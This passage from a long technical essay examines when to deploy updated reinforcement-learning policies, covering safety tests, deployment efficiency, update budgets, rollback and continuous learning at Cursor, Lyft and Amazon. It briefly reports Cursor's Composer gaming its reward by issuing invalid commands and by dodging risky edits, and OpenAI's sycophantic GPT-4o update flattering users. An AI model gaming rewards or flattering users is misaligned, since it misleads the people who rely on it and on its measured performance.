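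After several rounds, the operator can estimate how growth depends on performance, then decide whether to take a risk to raise the growth factor or act cautiously to improve the chance of survival. The paper gives no numerical rule for this choice, but the two cases are fairly clear from its model.

Suppose a service has 10,000 users, updates its policy every week, and has a weekly growth factor of 0.95. A candidate policy has a 30% chance of raising the factor to 1.05 and a 70% chance of lowering it to 0.90. After one week, the service would have 9,450 users on average with the candidate and 9,500 without it, so an operator that considers only the next week would reject it. But if the candidate fails and the operator restores the old policy after a week, the service ends the year with about 660 users, compared with 690 if it had never tried the candidate. If the candidate succeeds, the service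 ends the year with about 126,000. The operator has little to lose by trying the candidate because the service is certain to fail under the old policy.

Suppose the growth factor is already 1.05 but there are only 20 users. If the number of users each user brings in follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, the service has about a 14% chance of dying out through bad luck alone. With 100 users, the chance is about 1 in 19,000. A bad update could therefore ruin a small service that would otherwise have grown, while a larger one could probably survive it.

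Laroche and Tachet des Combes also suggest a way to avoid choosing between the two extremes. The operator can run several policies at once on different users, including an older one known to be safe. This limits how many users a bad candidate policy reaches while still letting the operator learn about it.

The argument is weaker for the systems with the longest commitment periods, because they go through fewer rounds. The orchard manufacturer would need 52 years for 52 releases. Over ten years, its 2,000 customers would fall to about 1,200 at a yearly factor of 0.95 or rise to about 3,300 at 1.05, a big difference but not one that would decide whether the company survives. The model also has no upper limit on users and leaves out a service's general reputation. Laroche and Tachet des Combes did not test it on data from a real service.

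### How few deployments can be enough

If each deployment is expensive, an operator will want to learn as much as possible from each. Matsushima and colleagues call a learner deployment-efficient if it changes its data-collecting policy only a few times before it can do the task. Their algorithm, BREMEN, starts with a random policy and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record a large batch of data.
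2. Train several models on all the data so far to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. Train a network to imitate the policy that collected the latest batch.
4. Start the new policy from this imitation, with some randomness added.
5. Improve the new policy on imagined trajectories, picking one of the models at random to predict each step and limiting how far the policy can move in each adjustment.

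An error in one model can make a bad action look good, but the other models are unlikely to have the same error. Steps 4 and 5 keep the new policy fairly close to the last one, where the models have data, but BREMEN does not require a candidate policy to pass a test against a baseline.

BREMEN learned simulated-robot tasks with 5 to 10 deployments of at least 100,000 observations each, compared with up to a million deployments for Soft Actor-Critic. ME-TRPO, an earlier method that also learns models of the environment, uses 100 to 300 deployments. When Matsushima and colleagues limited other methods to BREMEN's number of deployments, most made little progress.

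BREMEN also worked with small fixed datasets. On one robot, it used 50,000 observations from a policy that scored about 4,100 to train one that scored about 5,800. Two established offline methods produced policies worse than the one that collected the data. A fleet of 2,000 orchards produces 100,000 nightly records in 50 nights, so the manufacturer would have enough data by this standard, although orchards that share weather provide less information than independent ones. But with one release a year, 5 to 10 deployments would take 5 to 10 years.

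These results provide little evidence about safety because a simulated robot can fall over without consequence. Nobody would run a random irrigation policy in a real orchard for a season. Matsushima and colleagues support the design with a bound on how far the true return can fall below the predicted one, but the bound is too loose to certify a policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a model error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of about twice the largest possible return. They acknowledge that even a few deployments carry some risk, and that online Soft Actor-Critic sometimes reaches a better final policy.

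*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* gives the minimum number of deployments an algorithm needs, in the worst case, to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. Each deployment can collect a large but not exponentially large batch, with its size fixed in advance. In an environment with H steps, where d numbers describe each combination of state and action, an algorithm that always deploys deterministic policies needs on the order of d × H deployments. An algorithm that can mix policies at random needs about H, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

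The dependence on H comes from problems in which a learner has to do well early on to see what happens later. The paper's example is a treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, leaving the hospital with too little data to choose a good second stage. Treating more patients in the same deployment is a poor substitute for deploying again, because in the worst case the number of further steps that one deployment can explore grows only with the logarithm of the data. If d is 10, a million recorded steps let the learner advance by about six steps, up to a constant factor, and ten million by about seven.

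Random mixing helps because a deterministic policy explores only one course of action per deployment. The orchard manufacturer could assign different policies to different orchards in the same season, as Laroche and Tachet des Combes suggest for other reasons. The manufacturer would probably need far fewer deployments than the worst case, because every orchard reaches August whatever happens in May and produces data about late-season irrigation. The paper acknowledges that fewer deployments can be enough when all the states are easier to reach.

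Later work has mostly reduced the data needed. The 2022 paper's algorithm for mixed policies needs only H deployments, but its data requirement can become very large if some situations are hard to reach. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) also uses H deployments. Its algorithm needs about d²H⁵/ε² trajectories, to leading order, to find a policy within ε of the best. This main term does not depend on how hard situations are to reach, although the method still assumes that some policy can explore every direction. The algorithm doesn't use the reward while exploring, so an operator could reuse the same data if its goals changed, for instance because water became more expensive.

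Qiao and Wang also conclude that deployment efficiency is incompatible with keeping losses during learning as low as possible. If an algorithm uses five deployments of equal size, a fifth of all its trajectories come from a policy chosen before it has collected any data, whereas an online learner would abandon a poor policy much sooner. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* leaves open how to define, let alone guarantee, safety in this setting.

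### Errors that add up over repeated tests

An operator that applies a strict test at every update can still expect to approve a bad policy eventually. In the 2015 paper that introduced the held-out test, Thomas and colleagues stated that the chance of accepting a policy below the required level over k updates was at most 2δ, where δ is the error rate of each test. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1, in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

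At δ = 5%, the bound is 50% after ten updates and 100% after twenty, where it is uninformative. If the tests were independent, the chances would be about 40% and 64%. Thomas notes that the tests share training data, so they are not independent, and that nobody had shown whether the lower figures apply.

An operator can keep the total risk over ten updates below 5% by running each test at 0.5%. In the earlier example, where the candidate's estimated gain was 0.03, it would then need about 1,840 held-out trajectories to pass, up from about 750. An operator that wants a guarantee covering the whole series must therefore collect much more data for each update, or update less often.

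### A budget for harmful updates

Zhou and colleagues instead have the operator limit the expected number of harmful updates over the whole planning period. Their method then finds the schedule with the highest expected value within that limit. An update counts as harmful if the new policy has a lower average value than the one it replaces. The operator fixes the schedule before training the candidates, using records of how similar training runs went.

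Suppose a manufacturer runs its first policy in season 1 and trains a new candidate before each of the next three seasons. It expects the four policies to earn 0.50, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70 per season. It estimates that candidates 2, 3 and 4 have a 20%, 8% and 4% chance, respectively, of being worse than the first policy. Candidate 3 has a 30% chance of being worse than candidate 2. Candidate 4 has a 15% chance of being worse than candidate 2 and a 35% chance of being worse than candidate 3.

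| Seasons with an update | Average return | Expected harmful updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.550 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.08 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.590 | 0.43 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.600 | 0.35 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.615 | 0.85 |

The best schedule has updates in seasons 2 and 4 with a budget of 0.35, but only in season 3 with a budget of 0.10. The smaller budget changes the timing as well as the number of updates, which Zhou and colleagues also found in their experiments.

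With more candidates, there are soon too many schedules to list, so the method represents the problem as a graph. Each candidate is a point, and one more point marks the end of the period. An arrow from 2 to 4 means keeping candidate 2 through season 3 and replacing it in season 4. Each arrow is labeled with the return earned while the policy is in service and the chance that its replacement is worse. A schedule is a path from the first point to the last, and the method works one point at a time to find the best path for each possible amount of remaining budget. The chances can be added along a path even if the harms are related, because expected counts always add.

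This relies on candidates improving on average as data accumulate. If μ is the average improvement per period and σ measures its random variation, the chance that an update after a wait of h periods is harmful is approximately

Φ(−μ√h/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The expected improvement grows in proportion to h, but the random variation grows only with its square root. If μ/σ is 0.2, the chance is 16% after 25 periods and 2.3% after 100.

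Tightening the budget therefore lengthens the wait between updates only moderately. With the same ratio and a planning period of 1,000, the approximation gives a wait of about 60 periods for a budget of one harmful update, 125 for a budget of 0.1 and 205 for 0.01, so reducing the expected harm to a hundredth makes the wait a little over three times as long. Zhou and colleagues show that, over long planning periods, the wait grows roughly with the logarithm of the period's length divided by the budget.

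The method was tested on simulated treatment decisions with 60 possible update times. When improvements were large compared with the noise, a budget of 0.01 was enough to obtain 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity. The best schedule with equal intervals obtained 53%. Policies improved fastest early on, so the method did better by placing most of its updates in the first half of the period.

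The results on real data were much less encouraging. Zhou and colleagues used 19,285 patient records from the International Stroke Trial and defined success as being alive and independent after six months. They set aside 3,857 records for evaluation and resampled the rest into 500 simulated streams. In each stream, they trained a rule for prescribing aspirin on the first 4,000 records and retrained it after every 250 more, which gave 46 checkpoints.

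An operator would have needed a budget of at least 0.432 to update the first rule at all. Updating at every checkpoint would have led to an expected 22.5 harmful updates out of 45, so each was about as likely to do harm as good. Perhaps aspirin's effect varied too little between patients for 250 more records to improve the rule reliably.

The count does not measure how much harm these updates would have done. Successive rules probably treated most patients alike, so the typical loss may have been tiny. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits how often updates do harm but not how much harm they do. The percentile criterion has the same limitation.

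They also used the same estimates to choose the schedules and to measure their performance, so the reported values are probably somewhat too high, and they give no margins of error. Estimation errors could also push the true number of harmful updates over the budget. An extension of the method accounts for this, but it requires independent training histories, which resampling one trial does not provide. Because the operator fixes the schedule in advance, it would install a candidate on the planned date even if that candidate had turned out badly. An operator could add a test at each scheduled update, as an FDA change control plan does.

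The most important assumption here is that the deployed policy does not affect the data used to train later candidates. It holds for the stroke records because the trial gave aspirin to about half the patients, regardless of what any rule would have recommended. In the orchards, it would hold only because the logs never cover the proposed change. In that case, μ is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of harm no matter how long the engineers wait. The manufacturer could fix this by randomly varying the water in a few orchards each season, but those growers would bear the risk of an untested policy.

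## The case for making updates quicker and easier to reverse

Advocates of strict tests, expected value and learning over several rounds mostly treat the commitment period as fixed and disagree about which candidates to install. Behdin and colleagues would shorten it instead. If the irrigation manufacturer could spot a bad policy within a day and restore the old one for almost nothing, a candidate that loses $3 a day at each of 2,000 orchards would cost $6,000 instead of $1.2 million over a season. With losses that small, the manufacturer would have little reason to insist on 95% confidence.

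### The risks of a frozen policy

Behdin and colleagues call the usual practice "train-then-fix". Engineers train a policy, freeze it at deployment and retrain it when its performance falls below an acceptable level, so its performance over the years follows a sawtooth pattern. Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should instead keep learning in "measurable deployment", where it can't realistically find the best policy but still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. This definition excludes a checkers program that has solved the game, because it has nothing left to learn. It also excludes systems whose reward signal disappears or becomes unreliable after release, which can happen to a robot vacuum cleaner once it leaves the factory's test floor.

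The case for making updates quicker and easier to reverse rests on the four sources of change mentioned earlier: the policy's own actions, outside conditions, new goals, and situations that training never covered. For example, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can change what its users like, and a policy may treat a rare disaster as impossible until it happens.

Engineers can test a frozen policy thoroughly and list the ways it fails, but Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a policy is also risky, because it will either get worse as the world changes or need people to step in. This is a fair objection to treating the baseline as risk-free, but whether a policy that keeps learning is safer depends on how fast the frozen one gets worse and how often the learning one goes wrong.

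Their experiment shows how the decline can happen. A program applies force to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there, while simulated rust makes the joint steadily stiffer. One version keeps learning for 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copy its policy and run the copy without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the copies do as well as the learner once it has mastered the task. On the rusting one, they fall behind because they never learned to push hard enough, and the same trend appears across 30 runs. The researchers acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. They also chose how fast the joint rusts, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a real policy will get worse.

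### What decay costs

Suppose an irrigation policy earns $0.02 less per orchard each day than the day before, as conditions drift away from those in its training data. By day 200, it earns $4 a day less per orchard than it did at first, and the total loss is about $400 per orchard. After 400 days, the total is about $1,600. If δ is the daily decline and T is the commitment period in days, the total loss is δT²/2, so doubling the commitment period quadruples the loss.

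If a release costs c per orchard and fully restores the lost performance, the average daily cost of releases and decay is

c/T + δT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2c/δ). A release that costs $200,000 for 2,000 orchards costs $100 each, so the best interval is 100 days and the average cost is $2 per orchard per day. If over-the-air updates cut the cost of a release to $1 per orchard, the best interval falls to 10 days and the average cost to $0.20. Cheaper releases therefore also reduce the losses from decay.

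The formula overstates the benefit of frequent updates because it assumes that every update works. Under Zhou and colleagues' approximation, an update after a short wait is more likely to be harmful because there is less new data to learn from. An operator that updates ten times as often would probably install more bad policies, but keep each one for less time.

### Safety tests when conditions change

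Decay also makes the safety tests less reliable, because they use data from past seasons. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) address this in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* by testing the performance they forecast for a policy. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an environment in reinforcement learning, and a non-stationary one changes over time.

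*Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) uses the same idea to train policies. It estimates how a policy would have performed at each point in the past, fits a curve to those estimates and extends the curve into the future. Suppose a candidate's estimated gains over the baseline in five successive seasons are 0.10, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and −0.02. The average is 0.04, so an ordinary test with enough data would pass the candidate. Extending the trend gives a loss of 0.05 next season, so a test based on the forecast would reject it.

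Chandak and colleagues estimate the forecast's uncertainty with the wild bootstrap. It creates many artificial histories by randomly altering how far each past result lies from the trend, then makes a new forecast from each. Forecasts are less certain than averages. For example, with a straight line through five equally noisy seasons, the standard error of the prediction for the sixth is about 2.3 times that of the five-season average. A manufacturer that allows for change therefore needs more data to approve the same candidate, and may keep the baseline more often.

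Chandak and colleagues designed their guarantee for problems that change smoothly. The training method in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* also requires that past actions do not cause the change, and that no policy's performance suddenly jumps. Those conditions might hold for a slowly warming climate, but they would fail if one watering regime let salts build up in the soil, or if a new pest arrived in July. Among the sources of change that Behdin and colleagues list, gradual changes from outside suit this kind of forecasting best.

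### Two services that keep learning

One example from Behdin and colleagues is Cursor Tab, the service mentioned earlier that suggests a programmer's next code edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that it needs frequent releases because its training method estimates how to improve a policy from that policy's own actions. After each change, the engineers need data from the new version, so they release it to users, record which suggestions the users accept, and train again. A full cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

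In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward from showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions. The company does not explain how it made the comparison.

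Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company stopped focusing on acceptance for a similar product, because that focus could favour many short, simple suggestions. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion.

Cursor now uses the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Before each release, engineers run a set of tests on the new version and deploy it only if they find no significant decline. Cursor therefore still compares each candidate with a baseline, although it doesn't report using a formal confidence level.

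Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue an invalid command when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. When a system retrains every few hours, problems like these can both appear and be corrected quickly.

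The ride-hailing company Lyft goes further and updates its matching system while it runs. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates V(s), the money that a free driver at a given place and time can expect to earn from then on. Every few seconds, it matches waiting riders with drivers in a way that aims to maximise long-term earnings, then adjusts its estimates:

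V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the fare, d the length of the trip, s′ the driver's situation at the destination and α the learning rate. Suppose the estimated value of a driver's current position is $225, and a $45 trip ends somewhere worth $200. Ignoring the discount, the trip was worth $20 more than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises by $2, to $227.

Lyft ran switchback experiments for a month in 2021, alternating between the new system and the old one for everyone in a region. It could not test the new system on half its riders and compare them with the rest, because both groups share the same drivers. If the new system moved drivers to better places, it would help both groups. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so each period had to last more than four hours.

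The new system reduced the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver by 13%, and rider cancellations by 3%. Lyft estimates that this adds over $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft began the project in early 2020 and released the system in all its markets in late 2021, only after these experiments.

This is good evidence that a system can keep learning in a large business without obvious harm, but weaker evidence that the learning has to be continuous. The experiment compared the new system with Lyft's earlier matching method, which planned less far ahead. A reinforcement-learning policy trained on past trips and replaced once a week might have achieved much of the same gain. Behdin and colleagues attribute the results to online adaptation, but the switchback experiment didn't separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of planning ahead.

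### Running a candidate without letting it act

An operator that can't update every few hours can still limit its commitment to a new policy by introducing it in stages. The usual first step is a shadow run, in which the candidate receives the same live information as the baseline but only the baseline acts. The irrigation manufacturer could record every night how much water each policy would apply. This would reveal software faults, absurd watering amounts and how often the policies disagree, at no risk to the trees.

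A shadow run can't show what would have happened if the candidate had acted. The candidate also makes each decision under conditions that the baseline created. If the candidate had halved the water on Monday, the soil would have been drier on Tuesday, but a shadow run only tests it on soil the baseline watered.

*Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes a related check at Amazon, for a system that decides which app should answer a spoken request. Engineers kept about 50 examples from 10 to 15 faults users had reported. Some recorded an action users had complained about, and others the action they had wanted. Before a release, the engineers ran the new policy on these examples to see whether it repeated the old mistakes.

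A repeated mistake matters only if the policy, rather than a hand-written rule, would handle the request. The check combines the policy's certainty in the wrong action, C, with the chance that the request reaches the policy, Q. The chance that the request reaches the policy and the policy chooses the wrong action is at least C + Q − 1. If C is 99%, this minimum is 4% when Q is 5% and 89% when Q is 90%. If the minimum exceeds a chosen threshold, the engineers hold back the policy until they have updated the relevant rule. This protects users against known faults, but 50 examples won't reveal many new ones.

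### Small releases and automatic rollback

The next step is to let the candidate act for a small share of users. If the manufacturer installs the bad candidate in 20 orchards for 30 days, it loses $1,800, compared with $180,000 in all 2,000. But the loss is harder to detect in a small trial. Suppose average daily earnings vary between orchards with a standard deviation of $20, even under the same policy. The estimated difference between the 20 trial orchards and the rest then has a standard error of about $4.50, too large to reliably distinguish a true loss of $3 from chance variation. With 200 trial orchards, the standard error falls to about $1.50, but the cost of the trial rises to $18,000. An operator can start with a few orchards to detect large losses, then add more to detect smaller ones.

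Automatic rollback restores the old policy when a measure crosses a set limit. The operator has to keep a working copy of the old policy and choose a limit that chance alone will seldom trigger. If a good new policy has a 5% chance of failing each daily check, and the checks are independent, it is almost certain to fail at least once in 200 days. If the daily chance is one in 1,000, the policy still has an 18% chance of being withdrawn in that time.

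Such a limit also reverses the burden of proof. A strict test keeps the baseline unless the data show that the candidate is no worse, whereas automatic rollback keeps the candidate unless the data show that it is worse. A company could therefore combine a fairly loose test before a small release with a strict limit on losses afterwards.

Behdin and colleagues also recommend keeping fallback policies ready. This is slightly at odds with their main argument, because a fallback policy is itself frozen. If conditions have changed a lot since engineers last tested it, reverting to it may also be risky, so they need to keep retesting it while it is out of service.

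### Patches between full updates

Sometimes an operator can correct one fault without replacing the whole policy. In the Amazon system that Ahuja and colleagues describe, engineers responded to a serious complaint by writing a rule that took the affected requests away from the learned policy. This stopped the fault quickly, but the rules accumulated and could become outdated under a later policy. The engineers therefore added the reported examples to the policy's training data so that it could handle those requests again.

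In tests, one such update corrected 70% of the failures among the training examples, which suggested that Amazon could retire a similar share of its rules. The updated policy also handled all the examples held back from training, but there were only about 17.

A small patch saves more when the model is large, as language models are. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) add a short block of learned numbers in front of everything a user types and leave the model's weights unchanged. They first train the patch to imitate a safer model's answers, then to prefer those answers over the original model's. The patch is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for a model with seven billion weights. The operator can undo the change by removing the patch.

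Arif and colleagues tested the patch on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, generating 25 responses to each. The original Llama-2 model produced at least one toxic response to 99.2% of the prompts, and the patched version to 12.5%. Instructing the model to generate safe responses reduced the figure only to 83.1%. The patch was less effective on Llama-3, where the figure fell from 98.3% to 45.8%.

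Patches for different faults can interfere with each other. In a separate experiment, a patch reduced the rate of toxic language from 100% to 43%. After further training to reduce gender bias, the rate rose to 58%, even though the researchers kept half of the earlier examples in the training data. When they averaged two separately trained patches, the rate returned to 100%. An operator therefore has to test each new patch together with the old ones.

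A patch also has to reach the device. At the rate worked out earlier for a slow public LoRaWAN link, sending 4.71 MB to a single valve would take about 25 years. People who run their own copies of a model can choose not to install the patch.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

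The faulty version was therefore in service for up to five days, although OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and had kept the old one. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old version and spent much of the remaining time discovering the problem. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the update reached a great many people even in a few days.

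The candidate had passed most of its tests. OpenAI had checked it on standard sets of questions and released it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead, which it later called the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence, because people often like flattery. One of the changes had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so the same kind of approval that helped shape the model also helped it pass the trial. In its first statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

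OpenAI responded partly by making its pre-release testing stricter. It added checks for sycophancy and said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some releases. Although the company could reverse an update within a day, it still concluded that it should have kept the baseline.

### What faster releases cannot shorten

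Advocates of caution can accept all of these techniques and still argue that they mostly suit services where the operator learns the result quickly and a single mistake does little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a badly matched rider waits a few more minutes. Azagirre and colleagues themselves note that companies mostly use online reinforcement learning in games, simulations and fairly low-risk applications.

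A small release limits how many orchards a bad candidate reaches, and better software makes that candidate easier to reverse, but neither shortens the time it takes to discover the fault. A Lyft experiment could switch systems every few hours because their effects settled within three hours. A fair test in an almond orchard takes about two seasons, so a switchback experiment there would need periods at least that long. Being able to send new software every hour wouldn't help the manufacturer find the fault sooner.

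The manufacturer could use a faster measure. Ding and Du's controller receives a reward for soil moisture and water use the next day, so it seems to meet the definition of measurable deployment. But a policy that learned from that reward every night could steadily improve moisture control while reducing next year's crop, much as the GPT-4o update improved short-term approval. Behdin and colleagues concede that their argument applies only where the operator can trust the reward signal. They suggest that a system with very delayed rewards may still learn from its own estimates of how good each situation is, but those estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

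Some harm also can't be undone, however quickly the operator reacts. Releasing a bad policy to 20 orchards first can save the trees in the other 1,980, but not those in the 20. Installing each pacemaker update carries a small risk, so frequent updates could do more harm than the faults they correct. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies.

The law can also delay an update that engineers have ready. A medical-device company might retrain a model in two hours and then wait months for permission to use it. An FDA change control plan can shorten that wait. But a policy that changes every few seconds, as Lyft's does, would be hard to fit into such a plan, because there would be no fixed version to test before it reached patients.

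## How often updates do harm and how often strict tests allow none

Advocates and critics of strict tests disagree partly about facts. They differ on how often a newly trained policy is worse than the old one, how much data it takes to certify an update, and how many good candidates a strict test rejects.

Whether a test is worth having depends on these rates. Suppose a test stops 95% of harmful candidates but also rejects half of the good ones. If a typical bad update loses as much as a typical good one gains, and switching is free, the manufacturer benefits from the test only if more than about 34% of its candidates are harmful. If the test rejects only a fifth of the good ones, that threshold falls to 17%. If the manufacturer counts losses ten times as heavily as gains, the test that rejects half is worthwhile once 5% of candidates are harmful.

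Most of the evidence on these rates comes from simulations, where researchers can calculate the true return of every policy.

### Ordinary training on a small grid

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with ordinary batch training, which builds a model of the environment from the records and picks the best policy in that model. In their main test, a program crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner. It moves in its chosen direction 75% of the time, slips to each side 10% of the time and goes backwards 5% of the time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. With a discount factor of 0.95, the baseline's expected return is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6, equivalent to crossings of roughly 18 and 10 steps.

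The researchers generated a dataset of between 10 and 10,000 crossings by the baseline, trained a policy with each method and calculated its true return. They did this 100,000 times and reported the mean return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but fell well short of the best policy. The worst 1% of its runs performed poorly, sometimes even with very large datasets, and more data did not always help. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to actions that the baseline takes very rarely, because one or two lucky outcomes in the data can make such an action look much better than it is.

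Such an action is usually missing from a small dataset, and the researchers gave missing actions the lowest possible value, so the program avoided them. If an action appears 0.1 times per dataset on average, it has about a 10% chance of appearing once or twice. That chance rises to 55% with ten times as much data and falls to 0.3% with a hundred times as much. This is probably why the danger can grow before it shrinks as the dataset grows.

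The researchers also repeated the experiment with data from a policy that chose directions at random. Ordinary training improved steadily with more of this data, and even its worst 1% of runs were safe with 100 or more crossings. So the risk from an unguarded candidate depends on both how many records the old policy left and how much it varied its actions.

SPIBB did better on both measures. The variant that may lower the probability of rarely recorded actions stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1% of runs, and its mean was among the highest. The version with the proven guarantee did slightly worse, and fell below the baseline only with a low threshold and datasets of 10 crossings. Caution therefore did not reduce the average return here.

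Petrik and colleagues had proposed a rival method that reduces the estimated reward of each action by κ/√N, where N is the number of records. With κ at 0.003, its mean performance matched the best, but some runs on small datasets did extremely badly. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary training, and at 0.004 its policy was too cautious to approach the goal. The theory behind the method calls for a κ of about 100 on this grid. Laroche and colleagues found 0.003 by trying many values in an environment they fully understood, which a manufacturer with one set of logs can't do.

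### Good baselines and poor ones

To see when SPIBB helps, Laroche and colleagues generated a new random environment with 50 states and four actions for every run. They set the baseline's return at a chosen point between the returns of a random policy and the best policy.

When the baseline was only a tenth of the way up the performance scale, ordinary training and the reward-reducing method had the highest mean performance and were also the safest, because nearly any change was an improvement. SPIBB gained little from smaller datasets because it copied the bad baseline, but it caught up once it had more data.

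With a baseline 90% of the way to the best policy, the methods performed similarly on average, but only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" is meant loosely here, because the researchers describe a score of −0.5 as still good on a scale where the baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. For this baseline, that score means a drop from 90% to 85% of the way to the best policy.

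An operator could apply this result without new theory. If agronomists have refined the weather-based replacement rule for decades, deploying a new policy without a strict test offers little gain and risks a large loss. If growers instead set the valves badly out of habit, a strict test mostly keeps those bad settings in place.

The worst-1% figures are averages, so they don't measure how often ordinary training did harm. Such an average can fall below the baseline because all 1,000 of the worst runs were slightly worse, or because 100 of them were terrible and the other 900 were fine. Harmful runs could therefore be 0.1% of all runs or most of them. Laroche and colleagues call catastrophic policies on the grid "fairly frequent", which suggests more than a few. The researchers calculated the true return of every policy, so counting the runs that ended below the baseline would give the actual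 share for this grid.

### The helicopter task

In larger problems exactly the same state never occurs twice, so the program can't count identical records. Laroche and colleagues tested a version of SPIBB that adds up similar records, weighted by distance, on a simulated helicopter whose position and speed vary continuously. A record of the same action at a distance of 0.3 counts as 0.7, and one at a distance of 1 or more counts as 0. The helicopter scores up to 10 for landing near a target and loses 1 if it flies too fast.

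The baseline was a partly trained policy with some randomness added. For each dataset size (10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 recorded steps), the researchers generated 20 datasets and trained 15 policies on each, which gave 300 runs per setting. For comparison, they used DQN, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action.

DQN made the policy worse on average. Its mean score with 10,000 steps was −0.5, and in the worst 10% of runs it got the lowest score possible. SPIBB beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of at least 8. On the grid, ordinary training improved the policy on average but did badly in its worst runs. Here, an operator who knew the averages would have rejected it without needing to consider the worst runs.

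The 300 runs provide less evidence than 300 independent runs would, because they share 20 datasets and the worst 30 runs may come from just two or three of those datasets. DQN was also designed to learn online, and later batch algorithms guard against overestimated values, so the result probably overstates the harm a candidate policy trained today would do.

### How much data a guarantee needs

Laroche and colleagues also give the number of records that would make ordinary training provably safe. With the same symbols as in the SPIBB theorem, every action in every state must appear at least

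N∧ = [8V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)

times. On the grid, there are 25 states and four actions, and no return exceeds 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and a discount factor of 0.95, this comes to

8 × 100 × 400 × 25.6 ≈ 8.2 million.

The 100 comes from the tolerance, the 400 from the discount factor, and the 25.6 from the logarithm. The grid has 100 combinations of state and action, so even if the records were spread evenly across them, the dataset would need at least 820 million records, or about 46 million crossings by the baseline. The largest dataset in the experiments had 10,000 crossings.

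The experiments mostly used SPIBB with thresholds between 5 and 20. At a threshold of 20, the SPIBB theorem allows the new policy to fall short of the baseline by up to 128, minus the improvement that the model predicts. No policy on this grid can lose more than 1, so the theorem does not guarantee the good results, which were observed in these particular environments.

SPIBB would need a threshold of about 32.8 million records to reduce that allowance to 0.1, four times the figure for ordinary training. The factor of four comes from a step in the proof that Laroche and colleagues suspect they could tighten. However, SPIBB needs that many records only for the actions it changes, while ordinary training needs enough records of every action in every state for its guarantee to hold.

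These numbers are so large because the theorem has to hold even for the worst possible environment with 25 states. Most environments are probably much easier, but an operator can't easily tell whether a new one is.

### When the bounds become useful

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, measured how much data several methods need before their guarantees become useful. In their simulation, a paddler on a river with 25 positions chooses among five actions. The paddler gets more reward the closer the boat stays to a waterfall, but returns to the start after going over it. The baseline policy, which takes a random action a fifth of the time, scores 29.5, compared with 20.7 for a completely random policy and 43.1 for the best policy.

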